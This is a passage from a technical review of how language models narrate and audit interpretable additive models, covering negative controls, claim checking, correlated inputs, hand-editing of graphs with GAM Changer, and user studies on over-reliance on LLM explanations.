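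The same limit applies to a narration of the pneumonia model. The sentence "Asthma lowers the predicted risk" would pass every check because the model contains that effect. A clinician still has to decide whether the model is right about patients.

### Negative controls and repeated runs

A claim check also can't stop a language model from presenting noise as a finding, as with the jump at age 2.5. To detect this, the analyst can run the same procedure on data with no real effects, as a negative control, and count the resulting findings.

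*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex in this way on 11 datasets from BLADE, each with a yes/no question. The agent analyzed the data and answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). For the control, the researchers shuffled every column independently, which destroys the relationships between columns.

They also made five changes that shouldn't affect a careful analyst. They added irrelevant columns, replaced the column names with neutral ones, mixed up the names, began the question with a strong belief that the answer was yes, or began it with a strong belief that the answer was no. They ran each change 20 times on the real data and 20 times on the shuffled data, which gave 100 answers on each for every question.

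The first check is whether the average answer on the real data is significantly above 50. The second measures how much the answers on real and shuffled data overlap:

overlap = ∫ min(f(x), g(x)) dx

Here f and g are the smoothed distributions of the two sets of answers. An overlap of 0 means they are completely separate, and 1 means they are identical. The researchers required an overlap below 0.2. The table shows four of the questions.

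| Question | Average, real data | Average, shuffled data | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do better-looking instructors get higher ratings? | 69.9 | 7.2 | 0.00 | Both |
| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 53.5 | 29.8 | 0.10 | Both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 55.8 | 17.3 | 0.28 | First only |
| Does having children reduce affairs? | 20.5 | 30.5 | 0.75 | Neither |

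Five datasets passed both checks, five passed neither, and one passed only the first. The agent usually answered no for the five that passed neither, so failing the checks doesn't mean it was wrong. More worryingly, every dataset got a yes in at least one run, including the six that failed a check. In one run on the shuffled data about affairs, the agent gave a score of 80 even though its own tests had p-values of 0.78 and 0.87.

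Asking an agent how reliable the answer was didn't help much. A supervising agent estimated how often a new analysis would score higher, and its estimates correlated only weakly with what happened (0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data). Repeating the analysis worked better. Eight of the 11 classifications settled within about ten runs, although the mortgage question needed nearly all 100.

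The analyst can shuffle only the outcome column, fit a new EBM and ask for a narration with the same prompt. The inputs stay the same, so a flag for negative albumin values would still be correct, but any effect the new model shows on the risk of death would be noise. If the language model describes about as many important effects as it did for the real model, its choice of effects means little. If the new graphs are almost flat, a good narrator should say so.

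Flipped graphs test whether the narrator follows the numbers. Repeated runs only show which claims depend on chance, and a claim that stays the same across runs can still be wrong. In *NEURON* (2026), a system that explains clinical predictions, the stability score reached its maximum because the narrations kept mentioning the same factors. A narrator that reversed the effect of asthma every time would get the same score.

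The checker also needs a control. Mermigkis and colleagues deliberately damaged correct explanations by reversing a relationship, swapping or omitting an input, inserting an invented statement or cutting off the text. An analyst can do the same with a few verified narrations and count how many errors the checker finds.

### Whether the checker makes the narrator redundant

If code can check whether a claim is true, it could also write the description, and a language model would seem to add only a risk of error. For the basic facts about a graph, I expect a template to work better, because it can report the highest interval, the largest jumps and the width of the bounds without reversing a sign.

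But checking claims with code doesn't determine which ones are worth making. The Titanic age graph allows 465 comparisons between two intervals, and 46 graphs of that length would allow more than 21,000. A program could verify them all, but nearly all would be useless to a reader. A negative contribution is strange for asthma but ordinary for being young, and nothing in the tables distinguishes the two cases. Someone has to supply that knowledge, either by writing down expectations in advance or by reading the graphs.

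A language model can do this, and it can suggest causes for a person to investigate. But its choices of what to mention are harder to check than the numbers it reports. For example, every sentence in GPT-4's summary of the pneumonia model could pass a check even if the summary left out asthma.

A program can at least expose such omissions by listing every graph the narration doesn't mention, and every jump or reversal that is large compared with its uncertainty and appears in none of the claims. The language model then has to describe each item or give a reason for leaving it out. The list for the pneumonia summary would include asthma, and the analyst could open its graph.

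## Deciding what a flagged effect means and whether to repair the model

After an analyst confirms a surprising effect in a flagged graph, someone has to find out why the model learned it. Lengerich and colleagues note that a flagged effect may require correcting the data, correcting the model or changing the underlying system, such as a hospital's treatment rules. The wrong remedy can make the model worse, and if the effect is a real discovery, the model needs no repair.

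### Possible causes and the evidence for each

| Cause | Typical sign | Evidence that would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Recording error | Impossible values | The original records |
| Missing values stored as a number | A jump at one exact value | A count of the cases with that value |
| Few cases | Wide bounds, often at the end of the range | Case counts, a second dataset |
| Treatment that follows the measurement | Risk falls or levels off past a round number | Records of who was treated |
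| Confounding by something unrecorded | A reversed direction despite plenty of data | Data on the missing factor, or an experiment |
| Correlated inputs | Two related inputs with opposite slopes | A new fit without one of them |
| Fitting method | A shape that other algorithms don't produce | Other algorithms, simulated data |
| Real discovery | None of the above explains it | New data from elsewhere, an experiment |

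More than one cause can affect the same graph. A language model can see most of the typical signs if the prompt includes case counts, but most of the evidence in the last column has to come from other sources.

Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, give an example of missing values that are hard to recognize. They trained several kinds of GAM on the records of 24,508 intensive care patients. One input, the PF ratio, measures how well oxygen passes from the air into a patient's blood. Doctors usually don't measure it in healthier patients, and the prepared data used the average, 332, for missing values. The EBM's graph drops sharply at 332 because the patients with that value were healthier than the rest. Unlike a sodium level of zero, 332 is a plausible measurement, so a table of permitted ranges wouldn't catch the problem, but a count of patients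 at each exact value would.

### The creatinine dip

GPT-4 generated two possible explanations for the fall in risk above a creatinine level of 5 mg/dL: too few patients or more aggressive care. These explanations require different tests.

Anyone with the pneumonia data can start to test whether the fall above 5 is due to chance by counting the patients in that range and checking how many of the resampled graphs contain the fall. A second dataset is better evidence, since a chance pattern is unlikely to recur. Lengerich and colleagues found a similar fall in more recent records of 76,540 hospital stays, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the fall above 5. Chance remains a plausible explanation for the further fall that GPT-4 reported above 10.4, so both of GPT-4's reasons could be right, for different parts of the graph.

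Testing the treatment explanation requires records of who received dialysis and when. The pneumonia model's 46 inputs describe patients' condition and history, not their later treatment. The more recent records include treatments, and the jumps in the use of continuous dialysis support the explanation. But those patients were in intensive care at a single hospital and were treated decades after the pneumonia patients.

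A closer test would compare patients just below a treatment threshold with patients just above it. The two groups should be about equally sick, so a sharp difference in their death rates would probably come from the treatment. The test works only where doctors follow the threshold fairly strictly. Lengerich and colleagues say that definitive causal claims will require prospective studies, which follow new patients from the start.

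GPT-4 did not mention that people on long-term dialysis can have high creatinine even when they are stable. They could be less likely to die than patients with the same creatinine level whose kidneys have just failed. Separating the two groups would require each patient's kidney history.

### Correlated inputs

Another possible explanation for the dip is that the model has split an effect between two graphs. Creatinine and blood urea nitrogen both rise when the kidneys fail, and an additive model can divide an effect between two such inputs in many ways.

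Suppose two inputs, u and v, are almost identical, and the log-odds of death rise by 0.2 for each unit of either one. These three models then make nearly the same predictions:

- 0.2u
- 0.2v
- 0.5u − 0.3v

In the last model, v appears to protect patients. A language model could read the graph of v correctly, flag the falling line and suggest a medical reason for it, but the line would only reflect how the algorithm happened to divide the effect.

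The general problem is called concurvity. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, explain that it occurs when some function of one input is approximately a sum of functions of the others:

h1(x1) ≈ h2(x2) + … + hk(xk)

One can then add any multiple of h1 to the first graph and subtract the same multiple of the other functions from their own graphs, and the predictions hardly change. Centring doesn't prevent this, because it fixes only each graph's height.

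In one simulation, an outcome depends directly on inputs 1, 5 and 6, but input 5 is nearly the square of input 3. A GAM made of small neural networks had a typical error of 0.528 when trained on inputs 1, 5 and 6, and 0.539 when trained on inputs 1, 3 and 6. Both errors are close to the minimum of 0.5 set by random noise. An expert who saw only the second model could conclude that input 3 matters and never learn about input 5.

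Zhang and colleagues also tried a training penalty that makes the graphs less correlated. In their example, the graphs still depended on each other nonlinearly, so the separate effects were still hard to interpret. They recommend showing experts several models with similar accuracy instead of one. To check the creatinine dip, an analyst could refit the pneumonia model without blood urea nitrogen. If the dip remains, the correlation between creatinine and blood urea nitrogen probably did not cause it.

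### Equally accurate models with different graphs

The choice of algorithm also affects the graphs. Chang and colleagues used data on 6,172 defendants in Florida to compare GAMs that predict whether a defendant will be charged with a new crime. An ordinary EBM showed clear differences in predicted risk between racial groups. A greedy version, which adds each new tree to whichever input helps most at that moment, showed almost none. The two models had nearly the same AUC (0.743 for the ordinary EBM and 0.745 for the greedy one). The greedy version probably captured much of the same information through stronger inputs correlated with race. Correct descriptions of the two models would therefore differ on whether race matters. The greedy steps in InterpretML's current default training may also partly hide weak effects.

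An algorithm can also distort a graph when the data contains an abrupt change. In the intensive care data, a GAM made of smooth curves (splines) could not reproduce the drop at a PF ratio of 332. This distorted its graph from about 300 to 600, and the model underestimated the risk of patients whose real measurements were in that range.

EBMs have the opposite weakness, in that they can learn jumps that aren't real. On the same patients, the EBM's graph of systolic blood pressure dips near 175, 200 and 225, and Chang and colleagues attribute this to doctors treating patients more aggressively above those thresholds. But when they simulated outcomes from a smooth blood pressure curve, the EBM still learned a drop at 175 and a jump at 225, which weakens the treatment explanation for those two dips. An analyst can check any suspicious jump the same way, by fitting a smooth GAM, simulating outcomes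 from it and training an EBM on them. If the jump appears again, the algorithm may have produced it.

Accuracy doesn't show which algorithm produces the most truthful graphs. On the pneumonia data, the EBM and the spline model had AUCs of 0.853 and 0.852. Chang and colleagues used five sets of known graphs to simulate deaths for the same patients, and measured how well each algorithm recovered the graphs. On a scale from 0 for the worst algorithm to 100 for the best, the EBM's lowest score across the simulations was 40, and the spline model's was 4. Chang and colleagues favor tree-based GAMs overall, partly because these reveal problems in the data.

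Lengerich and colleagues found the asthma effect regardless of the algorithm, so it is unlikely to be an artefact of the fitting method. It could still be due to confounding, which would affect all the algorithms.

### What the new confidence intervals add

The training method of Fang and colleagues replaces the resampling behind an ordinary EBM's bands with a direct calculation. After enough rounds, each value on a graph is approximately a weighted sum of the training outcomes, r1y1 + r2y2 + … + rnyn. If the noise in the outcomes is independent with standard deviation σ, the standard error of that sum is

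σ √(r1² + r2² + … + rn²)

For a plain average of 100 outcomes, every weight is 0.01 and the standard error is σ/10. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors to each side.

The method also gives prediction intervals for new cases and a test of whether an input matters, which could help an analyst discard flags that are only noise. After training, the time needed to compute an interval depends on the number of steps in the graphs, usually capped at a few hundred, and not on the number of cases.

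However, the proof assumes a numerical outcome with the same amount of noise everywhere. It also assumes that the true graphs have no jumps, that no large group of cases shares a single input value, and that there are no pairwise effects. The pneumonia model doesn't fit these assumptions well, because death is a yes/no outcome, missing values pile up at zero, and treatment rules can create jumps.

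Even a perfect interval would measure only how much the graph would change if someone collected new data of the same kind and retrained the model. Asthmatics in the new data would again have received intensive care, so the interval could be narrow and entirely below zero, and the model would still be unsafe for deciding whom to send home.

### Correcting data, removing inputs and adding constraints

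When the data is bad, the best repair is usually to correct it and retrain the model. For example, marking the missing PF ratios as missing removes the drop at 332, and the rest of the graph then reflects real measurements.

Removing a suspicious input is easy but often ineffective, because correlated inputs can take over its effect. If an analyst removed asthma from the pneumonia model, the graph for chronic lung disease might absorb part of the asthma effect, where it would be harder to notice. Removal can also make predictions worse for particular groups. When Chang and colleagues removed sex from an EBM that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, its error rose by 5.8% for women and 1.5% for men.

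A monotone constraint forces a graph to move in only one direction. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) describes how to use economic reasoning and earlier research to choose such constraints for models of loan defaults. For example, a higher credit score cannot raise the predicted risk, and more late payments cannot lower it. Monotone constraints are unsuitable for inputs such as body temperature, where both extremes are dangerous. Like removal, a constraint applied during training can push the unwanted pattern into correlated inputs.

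### Editing graphs by hand

Because a GAM's predictions come directly from its graphs, a person can also change the model after training by editing a graph. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a browser tool for doing this. The user selects part of a graph and can flatten it, draw a straight line through it, set it to zero or make it monotone. The tool shows how the edit changes accuracy, overall and for the affected cases, and which groups those cases come from.

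GAM Changer makes a region monotone with isotonic regression, which finds the closest curve that never reverses direction and gives more weight to intervals with more cases. Suppose three neighboring intervals have values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, with 100, 100 and 300 patients. The last two values are in the wrong order for an increasing curve, so both become their weighted average, (100 × 0.5 + 300 × 0.3)/400 = 0.35.

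In the pneumonia model, the predicted risk drops for patients over 100. The team had no good evidence that these patients are safer, so they raised the risk to that of slightly younger patients. The edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients in their sample, and those 28 were disproportionately women. It turned two correct predictions into false alarms, which lowered accuracy by 0.0004, but such a small loss doesn't show that the edit was right.

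They also smoothed a jump in risk between the ages of 86 and 87, which they put at 4.89 percentage points. That figure probably leaves out the intercept, the same mistake GPT-4 made. In the similar graph that GPT-4 read, the contribution rises from 0.290 to 0.503 between the early and late eighties, which raises the risk by about 5 percentage points without the intercept and 3 with it.

A physician on the team also edited a model of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, trained on data from 26,564 children. The model predicted a lower risk for children with extremely low blood pressure. Only 19 of 5,000 children had readings in the most extreme range, and many of those readings were probably errors. The physician raised the predicted risk anyway, because missing a case of sepsis is worse than a false alarm. Wang and colleagues would make different edits for prostate cancer screening,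 where they consider false alarms much riskier. The right edit depends on how people will use the model, and a language model can't infer that use from a graph.

People who agree about the cause may still disagree about the repair. Seven data scientists tried the tool on a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay a loan. The model gave a lower score to people with almost no debt than to people with a little. Five of the seven found this reasonable, since people without debt often have little experience with credit. Two of those five raised the score anyway, one to keep the graph monotone and the other to avoid punishing people without debt. Another kept the pattern, and another wanted to consult a finance expert first.

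Experts in other fields edit EBMs too. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) uses an EBM to find severe storms in satellite images and edits the model without retraining it. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) proposes training the most accurate EBM first, then removing or adding terms on expert advice, even if accuracy falls.

### What the earthquake repair cost

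Hsiao and colleagues made a much larger repair than these edits. Besides correcting the effect of shallow groundwater, they changed the graphs for the strength of shaking and the distance to the nearest river. For groundwater and shaking, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the parts of each graph that agreed with physics and replaced the whole graph with that curve. For the river, they drew a step by hand. They also replaced the parts of three pairwise terms that differed most from the new curves.

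| Test sites | Original EBM | Edited EBM |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| False alarms, share of all sites | 6.9% | 12.2% |
| Missed cases, share of all sites | 13.2% | 12.8% |

The edits corrected 56 predictions and made 109 correct ones wrong. The 21 sites with very shallow groundwater are only about 0.4% of the training data, so correcting the model for such sites alone could not have caused a loss this large. Most of it must come from the broader changes.

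The pairwise edits may be part of the problem. A pairwise term should contain only the joint effect of two inputs beyond their separate effects, but Hsiao and colleagues filled the replaced cells with a rescaled sum of the two separate effects, so the edited model counts those effects twice. After the edits, the term for river distance and shaking became the most important in the model.

At one site 90 meters from the river, the ground shook strongly but did not spread. The original EBM predicted this correctly, with river distance and shaking together contributing −3.7. The edit raised that contribution to +3.2, which multiplied the predicted odds of spreading by about 1,000 and made the prediction wrong. The researchers argue that the original model was right for the wrong reason. They suspect that the soil type, which is not in the data, kept the ground in place.

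If the researchers are right, the original model may have learned where in Christchurch the soil is stable, which would not help in another city. The edited model could do better there, but they tested both versions only on sites from the same earthquake. Adding soil type to the data would address the suspected cause directly.

### Why removing the asthma effect doesn't fix its cause

Wang and colleagues removed the asthma effect from the pneumonia model. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2021) report in *GAM CHANGER*, an earlier description of the tool, that this changes asthma's contribution from −0.2 to 0. With the overall death rate of 10.86% as a rough baseline, the predicted risk for a patient with asthma rises from 9.1% to 10.9%.

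But the edit adds no information about the risk of asthmatics who don't receive intensive care, which is what a hospital needs to know when deciding whom to send home. If untreated asthma really added 0.5 to the log-odds, for example, the risk would be 16.7%, and the edited model's estimate would still be far too low. Wang and colleagues call their edit conservative and say that further experiments are needed to see whether it goes far enough.

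Fixing the cause would require data on patients' care, ideally including asthmatics who did not receive early intensive treatment. Until then, a hospital could admit every pneumonia patient with asthma, whatever the model predicts. Patients with chronic lung disease or chest pain may need the same rule, since the effects of these conditions probably have a similar cause and remain in the model after the asthma edit.

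Smoothing can also remove useful evidence. Lengerich and colleagues take the creatinine dip as a sign that the treatment of the sickest patients works and might help patients with somewhat lower levels. If an analyst flattened the dip, the graph would look more sensible, but readers would no longer see a reason to extend the treatment. GAM Changer reduces this danger by saving every edit with a comment and letting users restore earlier versions. Its developers acknowledge that it can't prevent harmful edits or deliberate manipulation.

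### Repairs suggested by a language model

The 2023 paper by Lengerich and colleagues doesn't demonstrate any repairs, although its title says that language models "suggest repairs" and its abstract mentions repairs that would remove the anomalies. The GPT-4 answers it prints describe surprising effects, offer possible causes and often recommend further investigation, but none proposes a new value for a graph or a change to the data. On repairs, the paper says only that people can edit GAMs, and cites GAM Changer.

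No published test seems to have checked whether a language model's proposed edits to a component graph improve the additive model, though later research comes close in several ways. In *Talking Trees* (2025), GPT-5 builds decision trees and follows instructions about which inputs must have a monotone effect. The paper measures compliance on a scale from −1, when every case breaks the rule, to 1, when none does. GPT-5's trees scored close to 1, but people had chosen the direction of each effect, and conventional software can guarantee a perfect score.

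*Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents* (2026) uses language models to propose rules that relate columns of data, such as an equation that every row should satisfy. The models read sample rows, write each suspected rule as a short program, and revise it after a check against the full table. Because the rules describe the data, this approach could help find recording errors.

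Other methods use a language model's knowledge before training. *What Language Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes systems in which the language model helps choose inputs or supplies initial estimates of their effects. The paper warns that estimates taken from generated text vary from run to run.

Checking proposals against the data would not work for the asthma effect. The statement "asthma raises the risk of death" is false in the pneumonia records, so such a check would reject it. The unedited model would also be more accurate on test patients. An automated system that kept only the edits that improve accuracy would therefore leave in place the effects that most need attention.

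A fair test needs data with a known right answer. A tester could simulate patients with a known untreated risk, apply a treatment rule and train an EBM on the resulting deaths. The language model would have to name the likely cause, identify data that could confirm it and propose an edit. The tester could then compare the edited graph with the untreated risk. The test should also include graphs that need no repair, so the tester can count how often the language model "corrects" them, as GPT-4 might have done with blood pressure.

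## What happens when people read the narration instead of the graphs

A narration that passes every automatic check may still not help the person reading it. To find out whether it helps, we need to know how much people notice when they read the graphs on their own.

### How well people read the graphs alone

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine models that predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year in 1994. Six used InterpretML's GAM graphs, and five used SHAP plots of a similar black-box model. Several of InterpretML's developers were on the research team.

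The researchers had built six problems into the exercise. For example, they set the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, as someone might do to fill in missing values. This made the predictions spike at 38.

| Problem | Noticed by |
|---|---|
| Missing ages filled in with 38 | 4 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education included twice in different forms | 3 of 11 |
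| Working hours divided into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| Data from 1994 used for current predictions | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

Only the first four problems require finding a fault in a graph, and participants noticed those in 11 of 44 possible cases (25%). The test was fairly easy, because the researchers asked about each affected input and counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as a success. Participants still rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One GAM user saw the spike at 38 and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

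In a follow-up survey, 197 data scientists saw plots of the same data. For about half of them, the researchers had rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared most important. This group was less confident that the model was reasonable, but rated it about as ready for deployment as the others did. About two-thirds of all participants considered it ready.

The GAM users read their plots more accurately than the SHAP users and found the task less demanding. But only 1.9% of participants could accurately describe the score axis of the component graphs or the corresponding SHAP plots, and 47.6% didn't understand it at all. Many thought the scores were the model's predictions. GPT-4 made a similar mistake when it converted an age contribution directly into a 57% risk of death.

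People with more experience in machine learning read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Clinicians might be better than these data scientists at spotting medical oddities, though they may know less about log-odds. Either way, people could still use plenty of help reading a transparent model.

### Answering questions with the help of text

*TalkToModel* tested its dialogue system with 45 health care workers and 13 machine learning professionals. Each person answered five questions about a diabetes model with the dialogue system and five similar ones with a dashboard of plots and statistics.

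| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Health care workers: questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Health care workers: correct, of those answered | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Professionals: questions answered | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Professionals: correct, of those answered | 62.5% | 100% |

If unanswered questions count as wrong, the health care workers got about 49% right with the dashboard and 79% with TalkToModel. The median time per question fell from 159 to 76 seconds. Preferences didn't closely match performance. The professionals made no mistakes in the answers they gave with TalkToModel, but only 54% of them said they would be more likely to use it, compared with 73% of the health care workers.

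TalkToModel's answers are reliable because a program computes them. The language model only translates the question into a query, and the system inserts the result into a template. Participants also had specific questions to answer, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for one patient, while an auditor has no such guidance about what to look for. The study is therefore good evidence for sending questions to the model's own functions, but weak evidence for free narration.

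Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, tested text that GPT-4 wrote freely from SHAP attributions. They asked 68 people without special training four kinds of question about credit decisions, each once with a story and once with a SHAP plot.

| Question | Story | Plot |
|---|---|---|
| Which one-sentence summary explains the assessment? | 83.8% | 33.8% |
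| How would changing two inputs affect the decision? | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Which statement matches the story or plot? | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| What credit decision would you make? | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The first two differences are statistically significant, and the third could be due to chance. The gain on the first question may be partly due to the prompt, which told GPT-4 to end each story with a summary. Readers could then compare the summaries. The last row gives the share of people who agreed with the model, so it doesn't show whether their decisions were good.

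In a separate survey by Martens and colleagues, 66 general readers found the stories convincing in 93.2% of cases, and 36 data scientists did so in 77.8%. Only 39% of the data scientists said the stories made them more confident in their own understanding, but 92% expected the stories to do this for a general audience.

A convincing story can still be wrong. In one of the stories printed in the paper, a loan applicant lives in "their own house", although the table above the story lists the applicant as renting. Rating how convincing the story is would not reveal this error.

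### Liking an explanation and deciding better

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel kept the plots and added narrations to them. They showed 128 people seven displays with and without text from GPT-5.6 Sol. One display contained partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average prediction changes with one input and look much like component graphs. With the text, people's ratings of their own understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and their trust in the predictions rose from 3.76 to 4.01. People who rarely used such tools gained the most.

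The researchers didn't test whether anyone had understood the plots correctly. The text may also have raised trust for reasons unrelated to the plots, because GPT-5.6 Sol was prompted to mention any improvements in accuracy. In one explanation, for a heatmap of a circuit board, people read that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge whether a person had a high income or whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, either alone or with an explanation in one of three styles, from neutral to extremely persuasive. The explanations didn't significantly affect accuracy. People followed GPT-4o more often when it gave a neutral explanation, and an exploratory analysis suggests that much of the increase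 came from cases where GPT-4o was wrong. The study shows how people respond to fluent reasons in general, since GPT-4o wasn't describing a separate model.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared plots with conversation more directly. In the study, 306 people judged ten loan applications. Each person first decided alone, then saw a prediction and could change the decision. The predictions were right 70% of the time. One group saw only the predictions, and the others also had explanations, in a dashboard or through one of three chat interfaces.

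| Explanation | Final accuracy | Switched to a correct prediction | Kept a correct answer when the prediction was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% |
| Scripted chat | 67% | 60% | 23% |
| Scripted chat about the person's own reasons | 64% | 52% | 26% |
| Chat with GPT-4 | 63% | 48% | 11% |

The differences in accuracy were not significant. All four kinds of explanation made people much more likely to over-rely on the system, abandoning a correct answer to follow a wrong one, and the chat with GPT-4 was significantly worse for this than the dashboard. The GPT-4 group took 62 minutes on average, compared with 34 for the dashboard group. The inputs that the GPT-4 group named as important matched the model's most important inputs less well than those named by the other groups with explanations.

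An auditor judges the model, not a loan applicant, so these percentages don't carry over directly. But a doctor who suspects an effect is wrong could drop the objection in the same way after reading a fluent explanation of it.

### Whether people catch a wrong narration

Language models sometimes reverse the direction of an effect, so it matters how often readers notice. No published study appears to have given people deliberately wrong narrations of a graph and counted how many they caught.

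The closest test with people is *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), in which high school graduates judged a language model's answers to difficult exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. Each of the five groups had 25 people and saw a different kind of explanation, or none.

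The published scores imply that people rejected about 47% of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation. They rejected about 42% when the explanation argued for the answer, and about 53% when it gave arguments for and against. Each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so chance could account for some of these differences. Still, the best group accepted nearly half the wrong answers, although the participants knew that their task was to find them.

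People may not recognize a bad explanation by how trustworthy it seems. Palod and colleagues cite work by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw only one kind of explanation rated unfaithful explanations just as trustworthy as genuine ones.

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested mismatched narrations on two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, rather than people. The models estimated how far a forecast of household electricity use was from actual use. A narration written for a different week raised their confidence about as much as the right one, and neither significantly improved their accuracy.

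In another experiment, the researchers corrupted the data behind the forecasts, for example by making past consumption in winter look unusually low. The language models recognized 30% of the resulting forecasts as unreliable when given no narration, but only 15% when given one that described the forecast as if it made sense. It is uncertain whether people would react the same way.

### An experiment that would settle the question

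There also appears to be no published study of people auditing a GAM with and without a language model. The problems that Kaur and colleagues planted are a good starting point for one. The experiment could have five steps:

1. Plant faults in six of 30 component graphs that experts consider plausible.
2. Have a current language model write the narration from an ordinary audit prompt. Record which faults it flags, omits or misreports.
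3. Randomly assign clinicians and data scientists to see only the graphs, only the narration, or both.
4. Ask everyone to list what looks wrong and where, without questions that point to particular inputs.
5. Count the faults found, the false alarms on the 24 unaltered graphs and the minutes spent. In the group with both, record which graphs people open.

To have the usual 80% probability of finding a significant difference between detection rates of 25% and 40%, a study needs about 150 independent chances to detect a fault in each group. With six faults per person, that would be 25 people per group. One person's answers tend to be related, so about 40 people per group would be safer.

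The analysis should separate the faults that the narration flags from those it misses. In an invented example, people with both the graphs and the narration find 80% of the flagged faults but only 10% of the others, because they rarely open graphs that the narration treats as normal. If the narration flags a share r of the faults, they find

0.8r + 0.1(1 − r)

of all the faults. People who find 25% from the graphs alone would do better with the narration if it flags more than 21% of the faults. Experts who find 60% alone would benefit only if it flags more than 71%. The same narration could therefore help beginners and harm experts, which is a reason to report their results separately.

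A second version could measure how many wrong statements people catch. The researchers would reverse the direction of the effect in a few sentences of the narration, including some about surprising effects, where the false version sounds more plausible than the truth. People who see only the narration can judge a sentence only by its plausibility. If people who also have the graphs catch no more errors, they probably aren't using the graphs to check the text.

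### Ways to keep the graph in view

Placing a graph next to the text doesn't ensure that people study the graph. In the experiment by Truss and colleagues, people spent only about 5% longer on pages with a narration, and that difference could be due to chance. The explanation of the circuit board had about 200 words, so people must have skimmed the text or spent less time on the plot.

One remedy is to link each sentence to the part of the graph it describes. When a reader selects "risk rises after 73", the software would highlight that part of the age graph. This is easy if the language model has already written each claim as a record with an input and an interval. No published test seems to have measured whether such links help auditors. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) provides indirect support. In its experiments, explanations made people rely more on wrong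 answers, but inconsistencies in the explanations could reduce this reliance. If a sentence said that risk rises but the highlighted line sloped downward, the reader could easily see the inconsistency.

Links can't lead readers to graphs that the narration never mentions, so the display should include those graphs as well. It should also explain the vertical axis, because few data scientists understood it. For patients over 88, it could show "odds multiplied by 1.65" beside the contribution of 0.503.

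Another option is to have people judge the graphs before they read the narration. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, everyone decided before seeing the predictions, and many still gave up correct answers. No group saw the predictions immediately, so it isn't clear whether deciding first helped.

Judging the graphs before reading the narration also produces two independent lists of faults, which can be used to estimate how many faults were missed. Suppose a clinician finds six real faults, the language model finds eight, and four are on both lists. A standard estimate of the total is 6 × 8 / 4 = 12. Together they have found ten, so about two may remain. The estimate is too low if both tend to miss the same faults. If the additive model has many graphs, the clinician could judge a random sample of them.

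The results of Palod and colleagues suggest asking for the best reason to believe each flagged effect and the best reason to doubt it. This seems more promising than the loan experiment's scripted chat about people's own reasons, which didn't significantly reduce over-reliance compared with the ordinary scripted chat.

Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing warnings about unusual data separately, before the narration, so that fluent text can't obscure them. For the pneumonia model, a program could print "no recorded heart rates between 40 and 120" above the heart-rate graph. They haven't tested whether such warnings work.
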